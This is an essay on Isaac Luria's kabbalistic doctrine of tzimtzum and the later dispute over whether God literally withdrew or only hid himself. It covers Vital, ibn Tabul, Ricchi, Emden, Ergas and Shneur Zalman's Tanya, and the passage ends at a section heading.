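# Literal and figurative tzimtzum: whether God's contraction leaves a free space

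## Luria's doctrine of contraction and the questions it left open

Tzimtzum, Hebrew for "contraction", is the act by which God made room for a finite world, according to the mystic Isaac Luria (1534–1572). Luria taught the doctrine during the last two years of his life in Safed, a town in the Galilee that had become a centre of kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. Later kabbalists disagreed about whether he meant that something of God really left the region where the world now stands, or that God only hid himself from the creatures he was about to make. Late in the eighteenth century, this disagreement became part of a communal quarrel in eastern Europe between the Hasidim, a revival movement, and their opponents, the Mitnagdim.

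### An infinite God and a second thing

According to an old rabbinic saying, God is the place of the world, but the world is not his place. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Tzimtzum*, a class from an Israeli academy of Talmud, uses the saying to explain the difficulty. God needs no space to exist in, and he holds the world roughly as space holds the things inside it. Before creation he was the only reality, but afterwards he shares existence with a world that to some degree runs itself. If God is infinite and fills everything, the world has nowhere to be, and if it does have a place, God seems to have stopped filling everything.

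Louis Jacobs, the British rabbi whose translation and commentary appear in My Jewish Learning's *God's Withdrawal*, explained that where God is there can be no creatures, because his majesty would overpower them and swallow them back into his being. God therefore has to produce an absence first, not just more room. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German rabbi, thought that reason alone required this. In a passage that Yeshivat Har Etzion translates, he argued that philosophers of every age accept the saying about God and place, and that nobody can imagine creation without a contraction, so no prophet or angel is needed to reveal it.

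### The sequence in *Etz Chaim*

In *Etz Chaim* ("Tree of Life"), Luria's chief pupil, Chaim Vital (1542–1620), wrote the account that most later readers used. It begins with the light of Ein Sof ("without end"), which filled all existence. Ein Sof is the kabbalists' name for God as infinite, before and beyond any relation to a world. Vital calls the light simple, meaning that it had no beginning or end and was equally dense everywhere.

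Then the will to create arose. In the preceding branch of *Sefer Etz Chaim*, which Sefaria publishes in Hebrew, Vital explains that God's powers and names had to become actual. He argues that a lord without servants cannot be called a lord, and that nobody can be merciful or patient without someone to be merciful or patient towards.

Ein Sof then contracted himself at the middle point of the light, and the light moved away from that point on every side, leaving what Vital calls the vacated space (chalal panui). Vital argues that this space had to be a circle. The light was equal everywhere, so it had to retreat equally in all directions, and in a square or a triangle it would have gone farther at the corners. An infinite light has no middle, and Kabbala Online's *Manifest from Non Manifest*, which translates the same passage, adds in brackets that the centre exists only relative to the space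 that is about to appear.

Ein Sof then sent a ray (kav) into the space, a single thin line of light running down from the light that still surrounded it. In *Sha‘ar ha-hakdamot (The Gate of Introductions)*, which Brian Ogren has translated in part, Vital explains that the line has to be thin so that a small gap of emptiness remains between the light outside and the light inside. If the two joined, everything would return to its original state, with Ein Sof alone. Nothing in the space could exist without some divine light, but too much would prevent anything from existing as itself. Whatever comes to exist there is connected to its maker "by way of that line alone".

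The worlds come last, beginning with Adam Kadmon ("primordial man"), a structure of light in human form. Below it are the worlds of Emanation, Creation, Formation and Action. The last of these is the physical universe or, according to many kabbalists, its spiritual counterpart. The light takes shape in ten sefirot, the attributes through which God acts, and each consists of light in a vessel. The earliest vessels could not bear their light and broke. In a separate passage of the same work, Vital derives human choice from this breaking. If the vessels had come out already repaired, he writes, everything would have been good, with no choice between good and evil and no reward or punishment. So in this text at least, emptying the space is not enough to make anyone free.

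### Ibn Tabul's version, and which of the two is Luria's

Joseph ibn Tabul, a North African who joined Luria's circle in 1570, gave a different account. He and Vital were rivals and did not get on. The encyclopedia entry *Joseph ibn Ṭabūl* reports that a printer eventually published ibn Tabul's main work under Vital's name.

In Ibn Tabul's *Derush Hefsi Bah*, the infinite light is not quite simple. All the future worlds are absorbed in it, along with the power that will one day give them limits. Ibn Tabul calls this power judgment (din), as opposed to mercy, which spreads without limit. At first the judgment affects the light no more than a grain of dust clouds a great sea. Then God gathers the scattered judgment into one place, and in Ibn Tabul's account this gathering causes the light to withdraw. A trace of the light (reshimu) stays behind, mixed with the judgment, and is to the earlier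 light as the sun's glow is to the sun.

In ibn Tabul's account, God leaves a hole the size of a needle's point in the boundary of the space. A point of light, which ibn Tabul names after yod, the smallest Hebrew letter, descends through the hole with a "measuring line". The line sorts the mixture by making the judgment into a vessel and putting the light inside it, like a soul in a body. Part of the space becomes truly empty only after this sorting. In Vital's account, the space is empty from the moment the light retreats, and the ray is only a pipe.

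The trace comes from ibn Tabul's account of the first contraction. Vital mentions none in his, though he does describe traces at a later stage, when lights in the worlds below depart and leave something of themselves behind. Later writers combined the two accounts, deriving vessels from the trace and the light inside them from the ray, so their readers will expect to find the trace in Vital's *Etz Chaim*. The difference matters for the whole dispute because if a trace remained, even a real withdrawal left something of God in the space, whereas without one the space held nothing of him until the ray arrived.

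Luria wrote almost nothing, and nothing at all about the contraction. According to *Diminished Light?*, a Jewish Review of Books review of Christoph Schulte's history of the doctrine, we have only his students' competing testimonies. Hoffman (2021), in *עיון מחודש בסוגיית הצמצום בקבלת האר"י* (*The Lurianic Zimzum Revisited*), counts five different descriptions in the students' writings and asks which comes closest to what Luria taught.

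Isaiah Tishby, who raised the question in the 1940s, preferred ibn Tabul's account. He relied on a commentary on the Zohar, the central book of medieval kabbalah, which scholars believed Luria had written himself and which closely matched ibn Tabul's account. Tishby concluded that Vital had blurred a dangerous teaching, that the root of evil lies in the infinite God. Yosef Avivi later showed that ibn Tabul had written the commentary, so the match was not independent evidence for ibn Tabul's version. Digital Scriptorium's catalogue entry for one manuscript, *Columbia University Rare Book & Manuscript Library, MS X893 Y73*, still lists both Gershom Scholem's attribution to Luria and Avivi's to ibn Tabul.

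Two other scholars traced both versions to Luria. Ronit Meroz proposed that Luria changed his mind, first teaching that God had judgment mixed into him and later that God was pure unity. Avivi proposed that Luria taught two aspects of one process, an inner and a surrounding one. Hoffman objects that Vital often records conflicting reports of what Luria said on other subjects, and would surely have done so here if he had heard two accounts. Hoffman argues instead that Vital preserved the doctrine and ibn Tabul went on developing it, by taking images from the breaking of the vessels and applying them to the contraction. His best evidence is the image of dust in water, which ibn Tabul used first in an early homily about the breaking and only later about Ein Sof. Ibn Tabul also claimed in several places to reveal secrets from heaven and to add details he had not heard from his teacher.

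This is an inference from ibn Tabul's habits, and Hoffman admits that nobody can be certain without a text by Luria. It is still the best supported of the four reconstructions. If it is right, the starker picture, in which the space is wholly empty, is closer to what Luria taught.

### Older meanings and missing hedges

Long before Luria, the rabbis used the verb for nearly the opposite of leaving. They said that God contracted his Presence between the staves of the ark, the chest in the sanctuary that held the tablets of the law, so that an unlimited Presence could be in a small place. In the thirteenth century Nachmanides, a Spanish kabbalist, described the divine light as contracting to the breadth of a hand. The publisher's description of Schulte's *Zimzum* (2023) gives the word a wide range of meanings, from withdrawal and retreat to limitation and concentration, but goes too far in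 crediting Luria with coining the kabbalistic term.

Moses Cordovero (1522–1570), the leading kabbalist of Safed before Luria, also used the word "tzimtzum". As Hoffman reads him, it meant a removal only when God withdraws his Presence and care from creatures below. Within the divine realm, it meant fitting the flow of light to the vessels that receive it, and "place" meant how much of God the sefirot or the righteous could grasp. A reader who came to Luria from Cordovero could therefore already know a figurative sense of the word.

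Ibn Tabul quotes the saying about the ark to explain Luria's contraction, but in the saying God goes to the place, while in ibn Tabul's account, as in Vital's, the light leaves it. Jacobs's translation combines the old sense of contraction with the new one in a single sentence, in which Ein Sof *concentrates* his being in the middle point and then withdraws the light from it.

Luria's pupils could have marked the withdrawal as a figure of speech with *kivyakhol*, "as it were", the standard Hebrew word for softening bold statements about God. Vital does use the word in *Etz Chaim*, but he applies it to God's motive and not to the contraction, saying that without a world God would not, as it were, be called complete. Hoffman, following Meroz, finds the word in a different text, *Hatchalat ha-Chokhmah* ("The Beginning of Wisdom"), and contrasts it with the accounts in Vital's and ibn Tabul's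 books, which contain no such softening.

*Kitzur Seder ha-Atzilut*, a short digest of Luria's system, offers a stronger hint. It calls something in the story "a parable and a likeness" meant to help people understand creation. Hoffman thinks this may be the one place where a pupil's circle treats the contraction as metaphor. He doubts that Vital wrote the digest and suggests Masud Azulai, another Safed scholar. The remark directly follows a line from the Zohar about air that splits and does not split, so it may refer only to the splitting. Hoffman calls the broader reading reasonable but not compulsory.

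Rachel Elior, Rivka Schatz-Uffenheimer and Yehuda Liebes, however, have argued that Luria meant to describe the upper worlds as they are, not to compose symbols. One of Vital's answers supports them. In the branch that Sefaria prints, he says God created this world when he did and no sooner because each world had to wait until the one above it was done. Jacobs comments that the kabbalists really thought of such processes as outside time. That may be true of Ein Sof, but it is hard to reconcile with what Vital says about the worlds.

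None of this means that Vital believed in a hole in space. Jacobs is right that kabbalists repeatedly warned their readers against that picture. The Har Etzion lecturer likewise says that those who think God really diminished his presence do not mean that a large volume shrank. A person can believe that God withdrew while denying that he has a size.

### Did God leave or hide, and was it God or his light?

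In *Tzimtzum (Contraction/Concealment)*, Drob distinguishes contraction as a change in what exists from contraction as a change in what creatures can know. He thinks Luria's theory needs both senses, but he firmly favors the second, concealment, in which God stays exactly as he was and a region comes about where he is not fully known. Drob compares God to the number 7 and the many things in the world to the expressions 21/3, 126/18 and 6.72 + 0.28. An infinite mind sees at once that these are all the number 7, while a limited mind sees three different things.

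In the illustration, 21/3 has no existence apart from 7, which shows the problem with the figurative reading. That reading keeps God whole, but it has to be joined to an account of what sort of existence is left for the people from whom he hides. A reader who takes the withdrawal literally can hold that the world really is something other than God, but then has to explain how an infinite being can leave any place.

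A further question is what withdrew or hid. Kabbalists distinguish the light, which is God's self-revelation or outflowing power, from its source, God's own essence. If the contraction affected only the light, God himself did not change, just as a lamp's flame does not change when a shutter closes and the room goes dark. But then his essence is presumably still in the vacated space, and it is unclear how empty that space is. If the contraction reached the source, the space is completely empty, but God has changed.

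*Etz Chaim* can be read as saying either that God contracted his essence or that he contracted only his light. In the Hebrew that Hoffman quotes, Ein Sof contracted "himself" (*et atzmo*), and "that light" then moved away. Ogren translates the first phrase as "withdrew Himself", and Jacobs writes "His being". The Kabbala Online translation has "His Infinite Essence", which specifies the essence where Vital used an ordinary reflexive pronoun. Ibn Tabul is clearer, writing that God contracted "his light". Elsewhere he says that nobody can speak of the Creator's essence at all, and he treats Ein Sof as a first spreading-out from that essence. On that view the contraction did not affect the essence itself, though Hoffman cautions that Ibn Tabul does not hold this view in all his writings.

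The first disagreement, over whether something of God really withdrew or he only concealed himself, got its labels later. The first view takes tzimtzum *ki-peshuto*, literally, and the second takes it *she-lo ki-peshuto*, not literally. According to Orot's *Book Review* of a study by Avinoam Fraenkel, these terms came into common use in a debate between two Italian kabbalists, Joseph Ergas and Immanuel Hai Ricchi. Combining the two sides of each disagreement gives four possible positions, which Menachem Mendel Schneerson, later the head of the Chabad movement, set out in a 1939 letter.

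### The two camps

Luria's doctrine was well over a century old when the men who made it a matter of communal politics began to teach. Israel ben Eliezer (c. 1700–1760), a healer and preacher in what is now western Ukraine, became famous as the Baal Shem Tov, "Master of the Good Name". His followers, the Hasidim, valued fervent prayer and looked for God in ordinary things. He told a parable of a king who surrounds himself with illusory walls, which fits the figurative reading his heirs would prefer, that God only appears to withdraw.

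The Hasidim's great opponent was Elijah ben Solomon (1720–1797), the Vilna Gaon ("genius of Vilna"), the most admired Talmudist of his age. In 1772, with his backing, the community leaders of Vilna banned the Hasidim from communal life, and the leaders of Brody in Galicia issued their own ban that year. The complaints were mostly about conduct, including separate prayer groups, a changed liturgy, noisy worship, and contempt for scholars. The Mitnagdim renewed the bans in 1781.

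Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), of the generation after the Baal Shem Tov, brought the theology into the open. He founded Chabad, the intellectual school of Hasidism. In a treatise on God's unity in his *Tanya*, first printed at the end of 1796, he explained the contraction as something that only conceals God. In the same Hebrew year, 5557, the Gaon wrote a letter accusing the Hasidim of finding their God "in every tree and every stone". The Gaon died in the autumn of 1797. Shneur Zalman reported hearing from the Gaon's disciples that their master considered the Hasidic idea heresy.

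The Gaon published nothing systematic on the contraction. His leading pupil, Chaim of Volozhin (1749–1821), founded the academy that became the model for later Lithuanian yeshivot and wrote about the contraction at length in *Nefesh ha-Chaim* ("The Soul of Life"). The book appeared posthumously in 1824, nearly three decades after the *Tanya*.

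## The view that God really withdrew

Kabbalists held the literal reading before it had a name. Meir Poppers, a seventeenth-century kabbalist, wrote in his notes to *Etz Chaim* that Vital and ibn Tabul seemed to have understood Luria's contraction literally. Naor's *Bridging the Kabbalistic Gap* reports the scholar Menachem Kallus's opinion that this is the earliest discussion of the question. The best-known defence of the literal reading came some seventy-five years after Poppers's death, from Immanuel Hai Ricchi (1688–1743), an Italian rabbi who had also written *Mishnat Chasidim*, a popular digest of Luria's teaching.

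Ricchi published his defence in *Yosher Levav* ("Uprightness of Heart") in 1737. The leading statement of the opposite view, *Shomer Emunim* ("Keeper of Faith") by Joseph Ergas of Livorno, had appeared a year earlier. The *Zimzum Quellen Register*, a list of primary sources on the doctrine, lists both as printed in Amsterdam. Ergas had died in 1730, so he could not answer Ricchi's book.

### The argument from God's honour

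Ricchi argued that anyone who cares about his Creator's honour should ask whether the figurative reading lowers it. If nothing withdrew, God's essence is still everywhere it was before creation, and so is now in low and disgusting things. Ricchi thought it an insult to God to place his essence there, so he concluded that the contraction was real. Sedley, in *Differing Views on Tzimtzum*, sums up the position of *Yosher Levav* as the claim that God's essence is not in the world.

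Jewish law gives this worry some support. Deuteronomy tells soldiers to bury their excrement outside the camp, because God walks in the camp and might turn away if he saw it. The rabbis also forbade prayer near filth. Someone raised on these rules would naturally think that God does not belong in a dunghill. But in the same verses God walks in the camp, which fits poorly with the view that his essence is nowhere in the world.

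A figurative reader can reply that dung disgusts only creatures with bodies, and that nothing can soil a being without one. This answers the worry about contamination, but Ricchi could say he meant dignity, since a king would disgrace himself by living in a sewer even if he stayed clean. But the rules of dignity also come from human courts, and it is hard to see why they should bind God. Ricchi's argument is strongest for a reader who already thinks that God's essence occupies places, which is the view Ergas accused literalists of holding.

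It also commits Ricchi to a strong form of literalism, in which God's essence withdrew as well as his light. If only the light had withdrawn, his essence would still be in the dunghill, and his honour would be no better protected.

### A withdrawal that creatures cannot notice

In chapter 15 of *Yosher Levav*, Ricchi says that for us "it is as if there was no Tzimtzum", but for Ein Sof the contraction is literal. This reverses the figurative reading, in which creatures experience a contraction and God does not.

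Fraenkel's *Rabbi Chaim Volozhin's Motivation to Write Nefesh HaChaim* explains his reason, which concerns the trace. The trace has more creative intensity than any creature can imagine, so creatures cannot tell it apart from Ein Sof, and they relate to both in the same way. Compared with Ein Sof, however, the trace is so slight that it resembles a physical thing. Similarly, a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms gives the same reading for a sack of cement and a loaded truck, though the truck is far heavier.

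If Ricchi is right, a worshipper's feeling that God fills everything is not evidence against the withdrawal, because she would feel the same whether or not it had happened. For the same reason, nobody could have discovered the withdrawal by experience, so Ricchi has to base his case on Luria's text and on argument.

Scholars disagree over what Ricchi meant. In his two-volume study *Nefesh HaTzimtzum*, Fraenkel presented Ricchi as holding that the contraction is literal from our point of view. Naor objected that Ricchi "clearly writes the opposite". Fraenkel answered that the sentence in chapter 15 concerns only the state after the contraction, when the trace already exists, and that Ricchi gives his general position in chapter 13. There Ricchi admits that he cannot imagine how God contracted himself, since no space was empty of God, and blames his own lack of knowledge. Fraenkel takes this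 to mean that God's perspective is unknowable and that the removal is literal only as creatures see it.

Naor has the better case. In chapter 13 Ricchi admits that he does not know how God withdrew, but he does not doubt that God did. The context Fraenkel supplies for chapter 15 explains why creatures miss the contraction, but it does not undo Ricchi's claim there that the contraction is literal for Ein Sof.

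### Room for a real world

In *Mitpachat Sefarim* (1768), Jacob Emden scolded Ricchi for arguing at such length that the contraction was literal, when "certainly, absolutely" nobody should take it any other way. Emden considered this one of the assumptions a believer starts from. In Naor's translation, he says that only an unbeliever who denies that God created the world would disagree.

His central argument links contraction to creation. Before creation only God existed, and to create is to bring about something that is not God. If God still fills all of reality exactly as he did before, nothing else has come to exist. So whoever denies that God made room also denies, perhaps without noticing, that God made a world. Yeshivat Har Etzion describes Emden's view similarly, saying that God really diminishes his presence so that something independent can exist outside him.

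To make the emptiness conceivable, Emden compared it to the vacuum that a pump creates. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition had taught that an empty place was impossible, but in the seventeenth century Otto von Guericke and Robert Boyle used pumps to draw most of the air out of closed vessels. With each stroke of a piston pump, air from the vessel spreads into the cylinder, and the piston then pushes that air outside. If the cylinder is as large as the vessel, each stroke removes half of the remaining air, so about a thousandth is left after ten strokes.

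The comparison fits Luria's story in ways that Emden may not have intended. The pump empties a region that air still surrounds on all sides. It never removes all the air, which matches the trace that remains after the contraction. Opening the vessel wide would let the air rush back and fill the vacuum, but a narrow tube admits only a trickle, like Vital's ray.

The pump analogy can persuade a reader that a gap in something all-pervading is conceivable, but it fails on the hardest question in the dispute, whether God is the kind of thing that can have a gap. A pump acts on air from outside, and the air is a body that can move elsewhere. Nothing exists outside Ein Sof to do the pumping, and an infinite light has nowhere else to go.

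Emden's claim that nobody can imagine creation without a contraction is also too strong. The medieval Jewish philosophers Saadia Gaon and Maimonides taught that God created the world from nothing, and neither thought God had to withdraw first. Emden could answer that they had not faced the kabbalists' version of the problem, in which a light already fills all existence. He did not claim to understand the whole matter, and he calls the contraction a mystery that is "exceedingly awesome" in Yeshivat Har Etzion's translation. Like Ricchi, he thought reason could establish that God contracted but not how.

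Emden's position shows that a literalist was not necessarily a Sabbatian, a believer in the failed messiah Shabbatai Tzvi. Many of the period's kabbalistic quarrels involved the Sabbatians, and Fraenkel distinguishes a Sabbatian literalism from an acceptable kind. Naor calls the distinction a straw man and points out that Emden, the Sabbatians' most determined enemy, took the contraction as literally as anyone.

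Shlomo Elyashiv (1841–1926), a Lithuanian kabbalist known as the Leshem after his main work, *Leshem Shevo ve-Achlamah*, adopted the literal view of tzimtzum out of concern for the commandments. In that book and in letters to a fellow kabbalist, Naftali Herz Weidenbaum, he accepted the literal interpretation in Ricchi's *Yosher Levav*. He believed that the Vilna Gaon had held it too.

Elyashiv complained of kabbalists who taught that the world and human beings have no real existence, and that people only perceive themselves as living in a world. He protested that these teachers were destroying the truth of the whole Torah without realizing it. The implied argument is that a commandment requires one being to give it and another who can obey or disobey it. Theft, for example, requires a thief, an owner and something to steal. If all of these are only appearances, the law against theft forbids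 nothing, and there is nobody to reward or punish. Elyashiv's opponents agreed that the Torah is true, so they should also accept that the people it addresses are real, and reject any reading of the contraction that implies otherwise.

Tamar Ross, an Israeli scholar of Jewish thought, describes the same problem in *The Doctrine of "Tzimtzum Shelo Kepshuto" and Its Power* (2014) but does not draw Elyashiv's conclusion. She writes that a life of law presupposes a world of many distinct things, in which holy differs from profane and good from evil, and that an undifferentiated divine unity dissolves those distinctions. She also warns of a practical danger, that someone who believes only an illusion of selfhood separates him from God may conclude that a change of consciousness is enough to unite them, which would make the patient work of keeping commandments seem unnecessary.

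But Ross also argues that both Hasidim and Mitnagdim kept the figurative reading and limited the danger by distinguishing God's point of view from ours. Elyashiv's argument refutes the view that the world is only an illusion. To refute those who say the world has its own reality from our point of view, he still has to show that this lesser reality is not enough to support obligations.

### Ergas's objections

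Ergas, in *Shomer Emunim*, argued for the figurative reading through a dialogue between two characters. One of them, Yehoyada, argues against literalism, and much of his case rests on beliefs about God that everyone in the dispute already accepted. Scriptural Mormonism's *Excerpts from Rabbi Yosef Ergas, Shomer Emunim* (2024) reprints some of the central passages in Fraenkel's translation. In one, Ergas quotes Isaiah Horowitz, an earlier kabbalist, on Maimonides' principle that God has no body. Horowitz concluded that nothing that happens to bodies, such as movement or standing still, happens to God. That would rule out a literal withdrawal, since withdrawal is a kind of movement.

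A real withdrawal would bring four things into God that do not belong there:

- **Place.** To leave a region, God must first have been in it as a body is in a room.
- **Parts.** The portion that left the middle is not the portion that was already at the edge, so God would have portions.
- **Boundary.** Where the retreat stops there is an edge, and whatever has an edge is finite.
- **Change.** God would be one way before the withdrawal and another way after it.

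Ergas was particularly strict in denying that God can change. He held that God's essence already includes every level of existence, so nothing can be added to it. In his view, Ein Sof cannot newly acquire even wisdom or will, and anyone who says otherwise blasphemes against God's unity.

Ergas also claimed that Luria himself supported his view. In the passages he quotes, Luria says that Ein Sof has no form at all and that people speak of forms above the ten sefirot only to give the human mind something it can grasp. Luria also forbids speculation about the inner essence of Adam Kadmon. Ergas reasoned that this ban must apply even more strongly to Ein Sof, the source from which Adam Kadmon emanates. He concluded that the circle with a line inside it is an analogy only for how Ein Sof gives to others, not for what Ein Sof is.

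This textual argument proves less than Ergas thought. In the disclaimers he quotes, Luria denies that Ein Sof has a shape. Literalists can accept this, since they do not think God has a shape either, so the passages do not show that the withdrawal itself is a figure of speech.

### What a literalist can answer

The most useful reply is that the light withdrew but God's essence did not. This largely avoids the problem of implying that God had a location. A patron can withdraw support from a theatre without leaving the building, because the support is something he was giving. Similarly, the vacated space can be whatever God's infinite giving no longer reaches, without being a place God once occupied.

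Ergas objected that a literal withdrawal would give God a boundary. An infinite God who gave up a finite region would still be infinite in size, but that doesn't answer the objection. An endless plane with a disc cut out of it still has infinite area, yet it now has an edge where the disc was. If the plane stands for God himself, the objection succeeds. If it stands for God's light, the edge marks only how far the light extends, which need not limit God himself.

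The problem of parts can be handled in the same way, provided that the light is distinct enough from God that its divisions are not his. In a more technical version of this reply, Elyashiv confined every contraction to Malkhut ("kingship"), the lowest of the ten sefirot, and called the place where the first one occurred "Malkhut of the Ein Sof". Fraenkel explains that the Malkhut of any level lies in a different dimension from the level itself, so a change in one doesn't affect the other. Kingship is a sensible choice because a king rules over other people. But Ergas would still want to know how Ein Sof, who has no multiplicity at all, can have a kingship that differs from the rest of him, and placing it in another dimension doesn't explain this.

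Change is the hardest of the four, even for a literalist who restricts the withdrawal to the light. A decision to give less looks like a new act of will, which Ergas had ruled out. But the literalist can raise the same objection against the figurative reading. Ergas also believed that God created the world, and a God who begins to conceal himself has a before and an after just as much as a God who begins to withdraw. Ross notes that some of Luria's disciples were already uneasy about using "before" and "after" of a timeless deity. A figurative reader can reply that nothing began on God's side, but then he must say the same about creation, which leads to the conclusion Emden warned against, that God did not really make anything.

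If only God's light withdrew, the literalist's view is surprisingly close to Ergas's. Both hold that God's essence is unaffected, and both connect Luria's images with what God gives. They disagree about whether God really gave less.

Ricchi cannot join them there, because his argument from honour requires the essence itself to be absent from base things. His main reply to Ergas is to admit that he does not know how God could do it. Ergas also said that no creature can perceive God's essence. Ricchi could use this to argue that nobody can know the essence is unable to contract, but it weakens his position more than Ergas's, because he makes a positive claim about the essence. Ergas says only what the essence is not, and that includes his denial that it withdrew.

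Emden's and Elyashiv's arguments do not need the stronger claim that God's essence withdrew. They require a world that is really other than God, and a real reduction of the light may be enough to provide it. But a literalist who holds that only the light was reduced still has to explain how anything can be other than God in a space where God's essence remains.

The bolder version damaged Ricchi's reputation. Tzadok ha-Kohen Rabinowitz, a later Hasidic master whom Naor quotes, called him a great and holy man who had erred in his faith by treating God as bodily. Tzadok thought the error required atonement but was not among the worst, and he cited Rabad, the medieval critic who had objected when Maimonides classed believers in a bodily God as heretics. In *Tanya*, Shneur Zalman of Liady had already accused literalists of attributing "corporeal events" to God. The charge is unfair as an account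 of what they believed, though the argument from honour leaves them open to it.

### What stays in the vacated space

Even a hostile witness did not accuse literalists of believing in an abandoned world. In the passage of the *Tanya* that Naor translates, Shneur Zalman describes them as thinking that God withdrew his essence from this world, "only that He supervises from above". Supervision here is providence, God's knowledge of the world and government of it. Literalists kept all of it. The two forms of their view differ over one item:

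| In the vacated space | If God's essence withdrew | If only the light withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| God's essence | Absent | Present |
| The infinite light | Absent | Absent |
| The trace | Present | Present |
| The ray | Present | Present |
| Providence | Complete | Complete |

The table includes the trace because Ricchi relied on it. A literalist who followed only Vital's account of the first contraction would leave the trace out.

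The ray keeps things in existence. A Lurianic passage that Sefaria's *Shever* reproduces in Hebrew says that even a lifeless stone would rot away without some illumination from God, which reaches it through one garment after another. The same passage describes the middle as truly vacant (*panui ba-emtza mamash*), for the same reason Vital gave for making the space a circle. So one author could hold both that God emptied the space and that nothing in it lasts a moment without him.

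On this view, therefore, God withdrew his essence but not his power. He knows what happens in the space, governs it and supplies the light by which each thing exists. The world also depends on his continued restraint, because he could end it at any time by widening the ray, which would return everything to Ein Sof.

It is difficult to keep God's power in the world while removing his essence. Sedley ascribes to the Vilna Gaon a version in which God's essence withdrew but his will never left. On this version, people can still connect with God because his will and his essence are ultimately one. But if they are one and the will is here, the essence would seem to be here as well. A literalist who avoids this by separating them divides God, which Ergas forbade. A better answer is that God's will is present in its effects, as a king's law is in force in a province he has never visited. But the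 king's law is carried by officials who exist apart from him, while the ray comes straight from the infinite light. The literalist therefore has to hold that the ray brings God's power all the way down to the stone and the dunghill without bringing God.

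## The Chabad view that God only hid himself

Shneur Zalman of Liadi thought that God's power could not be anywhere without God himself. He argues for this in *Shaar ha-Yichud ve-ha-Emunah* ("The Gate of Unity and Faith"), the short treatise that forms the second part of the *Tanya*. He begins with a verse in Deuteronomy in which Moses tells Israel to know that the Lord is God in heaven above and on the earth below, and that there is no other. Shneur Zalman asks why Israel needed such a solemn warning, since nobody would imagine a god soaking in the water beneath the earth. He takes the verse to mean that nothing at all exists besides God, not only that there are no other gods.

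### Creation at every instant

Shneur Zalman began with the Baal Shem Tov's reading of a line in Psalm 119, which says that God's word stands firm in the heavens forever. The Baal Shem Tov took this to mean that the words "Let there be a firmament" are still inside the firmament and keep it in existence. If their letters left for an instant, the heavens would become "naught and absolute nothingness", in the translation of *Lessons in Tanya*, a line-by-line Chabad commentary. Shneur Zalman credits the Baal Shem Tov with this teaching, though *26 Tishrei*, a Chabad study text, points out that it already appears in a much older rabbinic commentary on Psalms.

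Shneur Zalman holds that God is still creating even a stone. Luria had said that stones, earth and water have a kind of soul, and Shneur Zalman identifies this soul with the ten utterances by which God creates the world in Genesis. None of them mentions a stone, so he derives the word by exchanging letters. The 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet make 231 pairs (22 × 21 ÷ 2), which kabbalists called gates. By passing through these gates, the letters of the utterances eventually produce *even*, Hebrew for "stone". The life-force weakens along the way, because a single stone could not bear the power of the original words. The main claim, that God is making the stone now, does not depend on this derivation.

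In chapter 2, Shneur Zalman explains that people miss this because they picture God as a craftsman. A silversmith can leave a finished cup and it will remain, because he only reshaped silver that already existed. God created the world from nothing, so without him no material would remain. Shneur Zalman compares the world to the Red Sea, which stood upright only while a strong wind held it there. Yeshivat Har Etzion similarly contrasts a human maker, who detaches himself from the finished piece, with God, whose continuing involvement is all that keeps the world in existence.

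In his comparison with the sea, he assumes without proof that created things tend to fall back into nothing, as water falls under its own weight when the wind drops. A critic could reply that whatever God makes continues to exist until God destroys it. But literalists had little reason to raise this objection, since they too believed in continuous creation and held that a stone would rot away without light from God. The two sides disagreed about whether a thing that depends on God so completely is still something other than God.

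### The sunbeam inside the sun

Shneur Zalman writes in chapter 3 that if God let the eye see the life-force in a creature, its material body would not be visible at all. He compares creatures to sunlight. A sunbeam on the ground is plainly something, and people rightly call it that. The same light must be present in the sun, since light that travels so far must shine even more strongly at its source, but nobody could pick out a beam there because there is only the sun. Shneur Zalman says that creatures relate to the word that makes them as a beam inside the sun relates to the sun. Yeshivat Har Etzion traces the image to the Talmud, where Rabban Gamliel uses the sun to answer a heretic.

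Shneur Zalman points out where the analogy fails. The beam on the ground looks independent because the sun is somewhere else, but creatures are always inside their source. So by his own comparison they should have disappeared into God, and he has to explain why they seem not to have.

Shneur Zalman explains it by the contraction. In his system, the contraction lets a world besides God *seem* to exist, whereas Emden needed it so that such a world could actually exist.

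How much he meant by "nothing" is debatable. Adin Steinsaltz, the Israeli rabbi whose commentary appears in the Steinsaltz Center's *Shaar Hayichud Vehaemuna*, says that the Hebrew term *yesh*, usually translated "something", here means an independent way of being, and *ayin*, usually translated "nothing", means what lies beyond it. He does not take them to mean existence and nonexistence. He illustrates this with the moon, which shines only with reflected sunlight and cannot be seen when the sun is at its brightest. The moon is still in the sky at noon, so on this reading creatures exist, but not independently.

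The text is harsher than the illustration. In chapter 6 the earth is "naught and complete nothingness" before God. But such statements nearly always come with the qualifier that a creature is nothing *in relation to* its source, which leaves room for Steinsaltz's milder reading.

### One name gives life and another hides it

In chapters 4 to 6, Shneur Zalman assigns the two sides of creation to two names of God. The four-letter name, which Jews do not pronounce but call Havayah, stands for the light that brings things into existence. The name Elohim stands for *gevurah*, God's power to restrain, and serves as "a shield and a covering" over that light. The letters of Elohim add up to 86 (1 + 30 + 5 + 10 + 40), as do those of *ha-teva*, "nature" (5 + 9 + 2 + 70). Shneur Zalman took the match to mean that the ordinary course of nature conceals God.

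Yeshivat Har Etzion concludes that restraint in this system only keeps creatures from noticing the power they receive, so that they can go on believing that they exist by themselves. It does not regulate how much power they receive. This reading fits chapter 6 but is too simple for chapter 7, where Shneur Zalman describes a real reduction. He returns there to the stone, whose Hebrew name consists of the letter alef (1) and a divine name with the value 52. That name belongs to very high worlds, so its life-force has to pass through many contractions, each weakening it further, until it is faint enough to enter a stone.

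He uses two phrases from the Zohar to distinguish the hiding from the reduction. God "fills all worlds" through the life-force inside each creature, which God reduces to fit that creature. God also "encompasses all worlds" with a power he does not reduce. It is as fully present on earth as in heaven, though creatures cannot perceive it. So a stone receives less life-force than an angel, but God is just as present where the stone is.

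Shneur Zalman holds that God and his name Elohim are one, so the name cannot hide anything from him. The commentary on chapter 4 carried by Israel National News warns against inferring that, because God's power to conceal is as real as his power to reveal, creatures must be independent in God's eyes as well as in their own. In chapter 7 Shneur Zalman borrows a rabbinic image for God's speech, which clothes his kindness as a snail's shell clothes the snail. The shell is part of the snail's body. The image also suits the name Elohim, since the shell does not hide the snail from itself.

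This solves the puzzle about the verse. The last word of "there is no other," *od*, can describe something secondary or subordinate. According to Shneur Zalman, the earth does not count as even a secondary thing before God.

### Why God hides, and the two unities

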